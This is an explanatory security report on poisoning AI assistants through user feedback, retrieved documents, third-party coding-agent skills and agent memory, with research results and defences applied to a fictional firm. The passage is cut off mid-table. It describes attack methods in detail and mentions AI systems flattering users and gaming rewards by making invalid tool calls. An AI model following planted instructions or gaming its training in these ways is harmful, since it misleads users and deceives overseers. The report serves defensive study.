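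An attacker could deliberately accept insecure suggestions, and a few hours later the model might offer them slightly more often to everyone. Each update draws on so many users that one person's clicks are a tiny part of it. This dilution may be good protection, but relying on it without a test would be unwise, because in other kinds of training the number of poisoned examples has mattered much more than their share of the data.

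### Rewarding an answer the user can't write

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could change what a model tells other people. Such a user can rate the model's answers but not write them, so the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. After the company trains the model on these ratings, it may favour the false statement even when somebody else asks a plain question.

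The attacker's prompt has to resemble the questions other people will ask, or the training won't affect the model's answers to those questions. The model also has to give the false answer often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time, because then the reward wouldn't change its behavior.

The training formula explains why an even choice works best. Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO, which adjusts the model to make this number smaller for each rated answer:

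1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. The term z is the new model's average drift from the old one, and β sets how strongly training limits that drift. Training makes the number smaller by raising r after a thumbs-up, which makes the answer more likely, and by lowering r after a thumbs-down, which makes it less likely.

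How far one thumbs-up moves the model also depends on how likely the answer already was. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can reward the false answer in a share p of attempts, and each reward pushes the model by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The average push per attempt is then proportional to

p × (1 − p)

The value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the false answer, is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If the model gives the false answer only 5 per cent of the time, the value falls to 0.0475, and the attacker needs about five times as many attempts for the same effect.

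Models follow such instructions fairly well. When Hillel and colleagues asked for a random choice, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43 per cent of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 47 per cent of the time. Zephyr, another model of that size, included it in 68 per cent of its answers, sometimes with extra text around it.

### What the poisoned ratings changed

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 per cent afterwards, or 65 per cent if the attacker had added the plain question to the end of each prompt.

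The attack also worked on real-world topics. With false financial headlines, the model chose the false statement 81 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent. In a programming test, the attacker rewarded code that turned off a security check on web connections. The model then chose the insecure version 53 per cent of the time, and wrote it in 60 per cent of its answers to open-ended requests. A customer who copied that code might never notice, because it runs normally.

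Diluting the poisoned ratings with clean ones did little to weaken the attack. In the news test, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. That was only 8 percentage points lower than in the main experiment, where the share of poisoned ratings was about ten times as high. Hillel and colleagues suggest that clean ratings do little to counteract poisoned ones because they mostly concern other subjects.

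A general test of ability would not have revealed the attack. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many academic subjects, stayed about the same.

### Where the attack was weak

Most of these results come from forced choices between two answers, where random guessing would pick the false one half the time. The 51 per cent for the invented animal and 53 per cent for the code could therefore mean that the model no longer favoured the right answer but had not come to favour the wrong one. The 65 and 81 per cent results are better evidence that it had learned the false claims.

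The attack mostly failed to spread false facts when the model was asked open-ended questions, the kind people normally ask chatbots. With datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test, half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, a larger share than any ordinary user of a large chatbot supplies, and the model repeated the false claim in 16 per cent of answers.

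The hard part seems to be making the effect carry over from the attacker's artificial prompt to a plain question. When Hillel and colleagues put plain questions paired with false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated the falsehoods in 93 per cent of open-ended replies. Preference tuning can evidently teach a model new "facts", but an ordinary user has to teach them indirectly, which loses much of the effect. The insecure code probably carried over better because the model could already write it, and tuning only had to make it do so more often.

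The attack was also much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report figures of 11 per cent for forced choices and 5 per cent for open-ended answers, though they call the result comparable to KTO. They don't make clear whether the 11 per cent is the final rate or the increase, but either would be far below the 65 per cent with KTO.

| Test | Poisoned ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, forced choice | 200 of 2,000 | Rose from 5% to 51–65% |
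| Financial news, forced choice | 200 of 2,000 | Rose from 34% to 81% |
| Financial news, forced choice | 100 added to 10,000 clean | 73% |
| Insecure code, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False facts, open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| Invented animal, forced choice, with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |

Hillel and colleagues assigned all the ratings with a script, used models with only 7 billion parameters, and tested no defences. A commercial provider may filter its feedback or give it little weight. The experiment shows that an ordinary user can poison a model through ratings under favourable conditions, but not that anyone could do this to ChatGPT today. A small company that trains an open model on raw staff ratings would be much closer to the experimental conditions.

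### Dishonest raters and flipped labels

Earlier research focused on people paid to compare answers, who have more control than ordinary users. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr showed that malicious raters could plant a backdoor that lifts a model's restrictions. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, object that such attacks often assume access to the whole preference dataset. They also describe a 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues that needed only ordinary accounts. The attackers put trigger words into their own prompts, so the provider collected skewed ratings and trained its reward model on them.

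The company that runs the training can also be the attacker. Entezami and Naseh built a training platform that picked out comparisons about hate speech and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Swapping all of these comparisons lowered one reward model's overall accuracy from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent and another's from 66.7 to 63.4 per cent. Swapping a quarter of them lowered accuracy by about 2 points and 1 point respectively, which a customer could easily mistake for normal variation.

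Theorists have tried to calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO in a simplified type of model, where training only adjusts how much weight to give each feature of an answer. They proved that flipping one label changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, no matter what the model has learned so far. An attacker who wants the model to end up exactly at a chosen target therefore needs at least

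‖g‖ ÷ (2β)

flipped labels. Here g is the push that unpoisoned training would exert on a model already at the attacker's target, and ‖g‖ is its size. Each flip can cancel at most 2β of that push. If β is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips, and fewer can't work however cleverly the attacker chooses them. The true number may be much higher, and for some targets no set of flips is enough.

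In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), Nika, Nöther and colleagues considered an attacker who adds new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. As Yang and colleagues summarise the result, the number of comparisons the attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. That seems to contradict the news experiment, where 100 poisoned ratings worked among 10,000 clean ones.

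The likely explanation is that the attackers have different goals. In the theory, the attacker aims to dictate the model's behaviour on every prompt, so all the clean data works against the attack. In the experiment, the attacker wanted the model to accept one kind of claim, and few of the clean ratings concerned such claims. In Yang and colleagues' formula, g adds up the pushes from all the clean comparisons, so ratings on unrelated subjects hardly increase it.

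If this is right, Hollin would gain more from a few hundred trustworthy ratings about suppliers' bank details than from thousands about holiday pay. But the theory covers only simplified models, so its formula isn't a reliable way to calculate a safe number of ratings for a real assistant.

Nika and colleagues also found that models trained with DPO tend to stay closer to the original model under attack than those trained with a reward model, especially when the attacker's target is far from the original. The weak DPO result in *LLM Hypnosis* fits with this, although that experiment compared DPO with KTO rather than with reward-model training.

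### Tay and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and shut down 16 hours later, after it began posting racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

Lee didn't explain how the attack worked, according to PCWorld. Many people suspected that the attack used a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, and believed that Tay then added the phrases to its vocabulary. This was poisoning if Tay later used the phrases in conversations with other people, but misuse in public view if it only repeated them. Tay shows how quickly a group will attack a bot that learns or repeats in public, but it isn't good evidence about preference tuning.

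After OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, though no attacker was involved. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began rolling back the update on April 28.

The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much damage the ratings would have done alone.

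Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which looked good, and a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem, so a model trained to please its raters would naturally do well in it.

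Composer also learned unwanted behaviours from a reward based on user behaviour, again without an attacker. Jackson and colleagues found that it sometimes made deliberately invalid tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples and so did not penalise it. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The company noticed this because it was tracking how often the model edited code.

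### Limits per account

A limit on how many ratings count from each account stops one person from dominating the training data. If a company counts at most five per account, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned ratings must control

100 ÷ 5 = 20 accounts

An attacker can easily create twenty accounts on a free service that asks only for an email address. At Hollin, where each account belongs to an employee, the attacker would need the help or the passwords of 19 other employees. Without a limit on ratings per account, someone who rates forty answers every working day could supply more than 800 ratings a month.

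The limit has to cover a long enough period. If Hollin counts up to five ratings per account each month and keeps training the same model, two people could supply 100 poisoned ratings in ten months. The early ones might lose some of their effect by then, but it would be safer to limit each account's total on a given subject as well. Fewer than 100 might work on another model or subject, so that number isn't a safe threshold.

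Privacy rules make it harder to limit how much feedback is used from each person. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the account. A company that does this has to apply its limit before it removes the link, or replace each name with a random code. Limits also exclude some feedback from honest people who rate a lot, who may be the most careful raters.

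### Answers the prompt dictated

The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* leaves an obvious trace because the false statement is in the user's prompt. A company could measure how much each answer overlaps with its prompt and exclude ratings where the overlap is high. This would also remove many honest ratings, since people often ask a model to correct, shorten or quote their own text. The company could still use those ratings to improve its editing features, as long as it kept them out of training on factual questions.

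Such a filter would probably miss the insecure code. The prompt in that experiment asked for one unsafe setting and left the model to write the rest, so most of the answer was not in the prompt. An attacker could also hint at a false claim without stating it.

A stricter check would have the current model answer the user's question again without the surrounding instructions, and would discard the rating if the new answer disagrees with the rated one. That should catch the random-choice trick. But it would also discard ratings of unusually good answers, which the model seldom gives and could learn the most from.

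### Counting people instead of ratings

Average ratings are harder to manipulate when a company counts each person once. Suppose 29 employees each give a thumbs-down to a wrong answer about travel expenses, and one employee gives it 40 thumbs-ups. The wrong answer wins 40 to 29 if the company counts every rating, but loses 29 to 1 if it counts each account once.

This works only if enough honest people have rated the same thing. Nobody else is likely to ask about an invented animal, and perhaps three people at Hollin ever ask about a particular supplier's bank details. The firm could ignore feedback on a subject until ten accounts have rated it, but the assistant would learn nothing from ratings on rarer subjects. Careful averaging also doesn't help when most people share the same bias. If nearly everyone likes a bit of flattery, any sensible average of their ratings will favour it, as OpenAI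 found.

### Delays and fixed questions

Waiting before releasing an update gives a company time to look for fake accounts and test the new version. The delay is a problem for a product like Composer, whose developers want feedback on the same version they are training. Jackson and colleagues run tests before each release, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time for a person to investigate anything odd. Hollin retrains only once a month, so a week's delay would hardly matter. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some new versions before everyone else.

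During the delay, the company should ask the old and new versions the same fixed questions and review every answer that changed. The questions must cover things an attacker might want to change. Testing with TinyMMLU didn't reveal the poisoned ratings, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk.

Forced-choice questions make the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* look stronger than it would be in ordinary use, but that sensitivity also means they can give an early warning. The model's choices about the invented animal changed sharply while its open-ended answers stayed the same. If the share of wrong answers rose from 5 to 65 per cent, a test of 40 such questions would show 26 wrong answers instead of two. Hollin should write similar questions about payments, contracts and its main suppliers, and keep them from the people whose ratings it trains on. The questions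 will still miss attacks on subjects they don't cover.

Fixed questions can also help catch mistakes that limits can't stop. The accounts clerk who gave a thumbs-up to a supplier's false bank details, for example, was honest and rated only one answer. A question about that supplier's bank details, with the correct answer taken from a signed contract, could reveal the error before the new version reached the rest of the staff.

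Hollin could avoid most of these problems by using ratings only to choose which answers a knowledgeable employee should check, then fine-tuning on the corrected answers rather than on the raw ratings. Google has reviewers assess some chats and suggest better responses, which it uses to improve its models. If Hollin's staff flagged 500 answers a month and each took five minutes to check, the work would take about 42 hours.

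## Protecting shared documents, skills and search results

An edit to a wiki page can change the next answer an assistant gives, whereas a thumbs-up can affect other users only after the next round of training. But the edit can affect an answer only if the assistant's search retrieves the edited text from the collection for the model to read.

### How a passage gets into the context

Retrieval usually works in four steps:

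1. Software cuts each document into passages, for example of 100 words each.
2. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar vectors.
3. When someone asks a question, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to it.
4. The top few passages, often five, go into the context, and the model answers from them.

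This ranking doesn't account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it. A planted passage can change an answer only if it ranks near the top and the model then treats its claims as true or follows its instructions.

### Five passages among 2.7 million

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this attack on 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text. They chose a false answer to each of 100 factual questions and planted five passages per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer 97 per cent of the time.

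Each planted passage had one part that resembled the question and another that stated the false answer. When the passages contained only the part resembling the question, the search found all of them, but the attack succeeded 3 per cent of the time. When they contained only the false answer, the search found about half of them, and the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

The size of the collection gave almost no protection. The attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time in a collection of 21 million passages, because an attacker has to outrank only the passages relevant to one question. The search returned five passages, nearly all of them planted, so the model rarely received correct information.

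Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate to 87 per cent, and removing duplicate passages had no effect. A filter for unusual wording would also have discarded many genuine passages, because a language model had written the false statements in ordinary prose.

### Lower success in fuller collections

Later tests found that the attack's success depends heavily on how much correct material the collection holds. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that PoisonedRAG succeeded 62 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini. When they added more passages containing the correct answers, the success rate fell to 11 per cent with a medium-sized addition and 3 per cent with a large one.

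In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct passage per question, which left plenty of room for planted ones. But better attacks were less affected by adding correct passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes PoisonedRAG as effective only when planted passages outnumber correct ones in the search results. It introduces *CorruptRAG*, an attack designed to make each planted passage as persuasive as possible. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the success rate of the stronger of its two versions fell from 88 per cent to 50 and then 20 per cent as they added correct passages.

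At Hollin Supplies, a dozen wiki pages might mention holiday pay, while only one lists a supplier's bank details. The bank details are much easier to poison, and the damage would be greater. Hollin could copy them to more pages, but somebody would have to update every copy when the details changed.

The choice of model also matters. Zhang and colleagues found all ten models they tested vulnerable, although Claude resisted noticeably better than the rest. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one passage per question and found the false answer in 60 of 100 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 57 of 100 from a 70-billion-parameter one. All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

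How researchers count successes also makes a large difference. The figure of 60 includes every response that contained the false answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong had another model judge whether each response endorsed the false answer, the count fell to 35, with nine more unclear.

### Messages and documents from colleagues

A workplace assistant normally checks whether the person asking has permission to read a document, but it might not check whether the document's author should be able to influence the answer. An employee with no special privileges can therefore plant text that colleagues' assistants will read.

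In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor described such an attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. A member could post instructions in a public channel that nobody else had joined. If a colleague asked Slack AI about a secret kept in a private channel, the assistant could retrieve both the instructions and the secret, then show a link that, when clicked, would send the secret to the attacker. Slack first replied that its search was meant to include public channels a user hadn't joined. It later released a fix and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

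The same month, the security researcher Michael Bargury showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot answer an employee's question with an attacker's bank details. Microsoft said it was working with Bargury on the findings, and compared the risk to other things attackers can do once inside a company's systems. In June 2025, Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

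Vendors can block suspicious links and hidden instructions, but these defenses don't catch false information. A wiki page that gives the wrong account number, for example, contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

### What one web page can do

An attacker can plant a passage on the open web without an account at the victim's company. Bad pages can also cause problems without an attacker. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Google's AI Overviews, which suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web content.

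In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried it deliberately by publishing a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated the claim to people who asked about it, but Claude did not. Presumably nobody else had written about the subject, so the search had no correct page to return.

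Researchers disagree about whether propaganda networks can do the same with politics. The main example is Pravda, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5 per cent of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8 per cent. They argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly when little else has been written on a subject.

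The two results conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard asked about false claims it had already found on the network's sites, so its figure doesn't show how often someone with an ordinary question would get propaganda. A propagandist can still exploit a gap in coverage by writing about an obscure claim before anyone has debunked it. Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that planted text works best where correct text is scarce. The evidence for influence on well-covered subjects is much weaker.

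### Skills from public registries

Coding agents can install skills from public registries, and one such marketplace listed more than 631,000 skills in March 2026 without requiring a security review.

In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after an agent loads a malicious skill. They wrote 81 such skills by hand and used a model to expand the set to 1,070, covering 15 types of attack. They hid the harmful code in the examples and templates that skills normally contain, which agents tend to copy. They ran every skill on eight combinations of four coding agents and five models.

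The agents wrote or ran the harmful code in 11.6 to 33.5 per cent of trials, depending on the combination of agent and model, and ran it in 2.3 to 27.1 per cent. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it least often. That combination never ran the code when the skill openly told it to, so a test that uses only open instructions would make it look safer than it is.

| Model | Ran the code in Claude Code | Ran the code in OpenHands |
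|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 25.5% |

Claude Code has its own permission checks, while OpenHands relied on the model to refuse. Qu and colleagues conclude that these checks barely matter for a well-trained model such as Sonnet, but their figures don't really support this, since Sonnet ran the code more than four times as often in OpenHands as in Claude Code. The two programs also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the checks.

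Some of the attack success rates are probably too low. Two of the eight combinations, including MiniMax in OpenHands, crashed or timed out in more than 60 per cent of trials, and the researchers counted those trials as failed attacks. On the other hand, every trial began with the malicious skill already loaded, whereas a real attacker would first have to get somebody to install it.

An automatic scanner caught 90.7 per cent of the malicious skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model's own safeguards. The 90.7 per cent figure doesn't measure false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of a registry of 631,000 skills, reviewers would have more than 6,000 harmless ones to check.

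Having several models review each skill may help. Only 17 of the 1,070 skills got past all three models tested in Claude Code, although each model alone let through between 144 and 219. A company could have two or three models examine a skill before anyone installs it, and reject the skill if any of them flags it.

Qu and colleagues reported four vulnerabilities to the developers, who confirmed all of them and fixed two. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions without asking for separate permission. The OpenHands team added a warning that marks text from a project's files as untrusted, after which the agent refused in all three cases where the attack had previously succeeded. Three cases are too few to show that the warning works in general.

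Chu found no published defence against attacks that enter through registries and similar outside sources and persist across sessions. For now, Hollin would be safer keeping its own short list of approved skills, with a named person responsible for each, and storing fixed copies so that an outside author can't change a skill after approval.

### Write permissions and source ranking

Limiting who can edit a company's own documents is the most direct way to protect them. Hollin could let anyone edit the page on office parking but allow only the accounts team to edit supplier records. For pages that many people need to edit, the assistant could keep using the last approved version until somebody has checked the change. Checking takes staff time and leaves some answers out of date for a day or two. Limiting who can edit also doesn't protect against an approved editor who copies a false number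 from an email.

Permissions can't protect web search, so the software has to decide which sources to trust. *RADAR* (2026) describes a method that gives each passage a score:

S = v × e^(−i/k)

Here v measures how well the passage agrees with the others, i is its position in the search results, and k is the number of passages. With five passages, the first gets a weight of 0.82 and the fifth gets 0.37, so the first counts a little more than twice as much.

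Whether giving extra weight to the top search result helps depends on how the search ranks results. A web search engine considers a site's reputation, which an attacker can't easily fake. A company's document search may rank only by similarity to the question, and attackers write planted passages to score well on that. Giving extra weight to the top result could then help the attacker. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat both rank and date as unreliable.

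Telling the model to be careful can backfire. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35 to 61 per cent on one set of questions and from 42 to 55 per cent on another. The instruction didn't identify the unreliable passages, whereas the OpenHands warning labelled a particular source.

Detectors that look for odd search scores can fail when an attacker plants several passages. Two of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the false answer when one of five passages was planted, but none of 96 when all five were. This is probably because a single planted passage stands out from its neighbours, while five planted passages look alike. A company that tested its detector against only one planted passage would badly overestimate its protection.

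*TrustRAG*, which filters out suspicious passages and compares the rest with information the model learned in training, did best in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of seven defences. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62 to 5 per cent. Dahal and Xiong found that, with one planted passage, an adapted version reduced endorsements of the false answer from 35 to 11 in 100. But when there was no attack, their judging model could not classify 147 of the adapted version's 200 answers as right or wrong, so the method may make answers vaguer.

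These tests used general-knowledge questions, for which a model's own knowledge is a useful check. The model has never learned the bank details of Hollin's suppliers, so TrustRAG would probably help less with questions about them.

### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads several passages together, a planted one can affect how it treats the rest, for example with text stating that all the others are out of date. Xiang and colleagues prevent this with *RobustRAG*, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of those answers.

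For multiple-choice questions, the software can simply count votes. Suppose an attacker adds m passages, which push the m lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the results. The correct answer is certain to win if, among the genuine passages that remain,

votes for the correct answer − votes for the runner-up > m

As with the vote among separately trained models, this holds whatever the planted text contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

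Longer answers need another method, because two correct answers may use different words. In one version, RobustRAG picks out the keywords in each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then answers the question again from these keywords, without seeing the passages. The minimum count is the smaller of

α × n and β

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer and α and β are settings. Xiang and colleagues used 0.2 and 3 for short answers. With ten answers, a keyword must appear at least twice, so a false name found only in one planted passage drops out. With five answers the minimum would be one and the false name would stay, so a company that retrieves only five passages should choose a higher α.

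They tested the method on models with 7 billion parameters, using ten passages from Google Search, one of which an attacker could replace. The method guaranteed a correct answer for 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions about recent news, and for 26 to 38 per cent of questions requiring short written answers. It often answered correctly without a guarantee, and in actual attacks the false answer appeared at most 15 per cent of the time.

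Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same in most of the question-answering tests, but answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Biographies, which draw on many passages, lost some quality. The method is also poorly suited to questions that need facts from two documents, such as which of two suppliers offers the longer warranty, because no single passage contains the answer.

The guarantee holds only when planted passages are a small minority. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee nothing when five of ten passages were planted. In Zhang and colleagues' test, where most of the five retrieved passages were planted, RobustRAG only halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, from 62 to 31 per cent.

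*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also starts with a separate answer from each retrieved passage, but uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It then looks for the largest group of answers that don't contradict one another, using search rank to choose between groups. This avoids keyword matching, but a large enough group of planted passages can still determine the final answer.

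### One planted passage, then three

Suppose someone at Hollin asks which account to use for a supplier, and the search returns five passages. The table compares the results when the model reads all five together and when it answers from each one separately and takes a vote. The percentages come from Zou and colleagues' experiment with general-knowledge questions. The votes are calculated as if every genuine passage gives the correct account and every planted one gives the same false account.

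| Planted passages | False answer when read together | Vote, correct to false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 48% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 76% | 3 to 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 2 to 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 90% | 1 to 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 to 5 |

If an attacker plants one passage, voting guarantees the correct answer, because the four genuine passages give it a lead of four votes and the attacker can add only one.

Real search results are rarely this tidy. If only one genuine passage contains the account number and the other three only mention the supplier, the vote between the genuine and planted passages is tied at one to one. If two genuine passages give the current account and two older ones give an account the supplier has since closed, a single planted passage can make the closed account win by three to two.

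When three of the five passages are planted, the false account wins the vote three to two. Voting is then worse than reading the passages together, which avoided the false answer 16 per cent of the time. A person who had only these five passages and couldn't tell who wrote them would probably choose the false account too.

Hollin knows who wrote each passage because its wiki records edits. If one employee wrote all three planted passages, the software can count them as a single vote, and the correct account wins two to one. But three colleagues might each have copied the number from the same fraudulent email. The edit record would then show three authors for passages that came from one source.

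Hollin shouldn't rely on agreement between documents for something as important as a bank account number. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that some existing defences weigh sources against one another without checking the values against an authoritative table. Hollin's accounting system already has such a table, so the assistant could look up the account number there and refuse to answer if the supplier isn't listed.

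## Protecting what an agent remembers

An assistant writes much of its own memory, partly from emails and web pages that strangers wrote. Limiting who can edit the memory isn't enough, because an attacker only has to send something the assistant will read.

### How text becomes a memory

The assistant, or a separate program called a memory manager, decides which notes to save during a session or at its end. A note may stay in storage for months. When a later session loads it, the model usually treats it as prior knowledge. If the note came from an email or web page, that source is no longer in the context, so nothing there shows that a stranger supplied the information.

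Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for text to get into memory:

- The assistant obeys an instruction to save something. The instruction should come from the user, but it may be hidden in a document.
- The assistant has a standing instruction to save anything relevant or important, and judges for itself what qualifies.
- The conversation ends or grows too long, and the assistant condenses it into a summary that it keeps.
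- The assistant finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable skill.

They also identify nine weaknesses that let untrusted text through. Two are in the models, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Two more are in the instructions from developers, who are often vague about what the model should save and don't tell it to leave strangers' text out of its summaries.

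The other five weaknesses are in the surrounding software. Usually nothing checks a note after the model decides to save it, and text from every source shares one context. An outsider can trigger a summary by sending enough text to fill that context. Nothing inspects new skills either. Some assistants also refine their skills with use and count every run without an error as proof that the steps are right, so a planted step becomes harder to remove each time.

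### Poisoning a shared memory with ordinary questions

Some agents store each past question together with the reasoning they used to answer it. When a new question arrives, they look up similar ones and follow them as worked examples. If all users share this memory, one person's questions can affect the answers everyone gets. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user could exploit this with a method called MINJA.

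In their medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to bring up the records of patient B. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under B. The agent repeats the explanation in its own reasoning, and its memory stores the question with that reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent still looks under B because it finds its own earlier reasoning as an example. The last memory entries pair an ordinary question with the wrong reasoning, so they closely match what a doctor would ask.

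Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each target, the attacker sent 10 or 15 questions, mixed in with 30 or 50 from other users. On average, 98.2 per cent of the attacker's questions produced the intended record, and the agents used the wrong reasoning on 76.8 per cent of later questions about the target. The second figure ranged from 57 per cent on one set of hospital records to 98.9 per cent for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

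In these tests, the other users never asked about the target patient, but a real hospital's memory would usually hold some correct records about that patient. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), using a memory that already held six correct records, two of them about the patient. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate fell to about 7 per cent, from 62 per cent with an empty memory. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 53 per cent to zero.

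The protection weakened when the agent looked up more records for each question, because the poisoned records were more likely to be among them. With ten records instead of three, the attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent on Llama.

The re-test was small and somewhat favoured the defender. It used one pair of patients and gave the attacker two to four questions instead of 15. It also matched questions by counting differing characters, whereas most memory systems compare meanings. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that the millions of records in a real hospital would make the attack even harder, but nearly all of those records would concern other patients. In Dong and colleagues' tests, raising the number of unrelated questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69 to 31 per cent on one set of hospital records, but only from 98.9 to 97.8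 per cent in the shop.

The two papers are therefore compatible. A few correct records about the same subject protect an answer well, much as correct passages do in a document collection, but many records about other subjects may not. A new patient or supplier has no correct records yet and so lacks this protection.

### False notes in a private memory

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account, but it doesn't stop an outsider from poisoning that memory through a document the victim opens. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied this attack, "sleeper memory poisoning", in which hidden text in a document makes the assistant save a false statement about the user, such as that they prefer a certain brand or always want finished files uploaded to a certain address.

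The search for text that worked across many documents used one model to write attacks and another to explain why some failed. When models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of false notes about preferences, beliefs and similar matters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 per cent of notes meant to change what an agent does, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 per cent. An older attack that hid the note in a fake user review worked on GPT-5.5 only about 4 per cent of the time, so a company that tested its assistant only with crude attacks would think it much safer than it is.

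A saved note does harm only if a later session recalls it and the model then acts on it. The chance that the whole attack works is therefore

saved × recalled × used

where "recalled" is the share of saved notes that come up later, and "used" is the share of recalled notes that change the model's behaviour. The table applies this to notes about an agent's actions, with a separate memory manager and a later task related to the note.

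| Model | Saved | Recalled | Used | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
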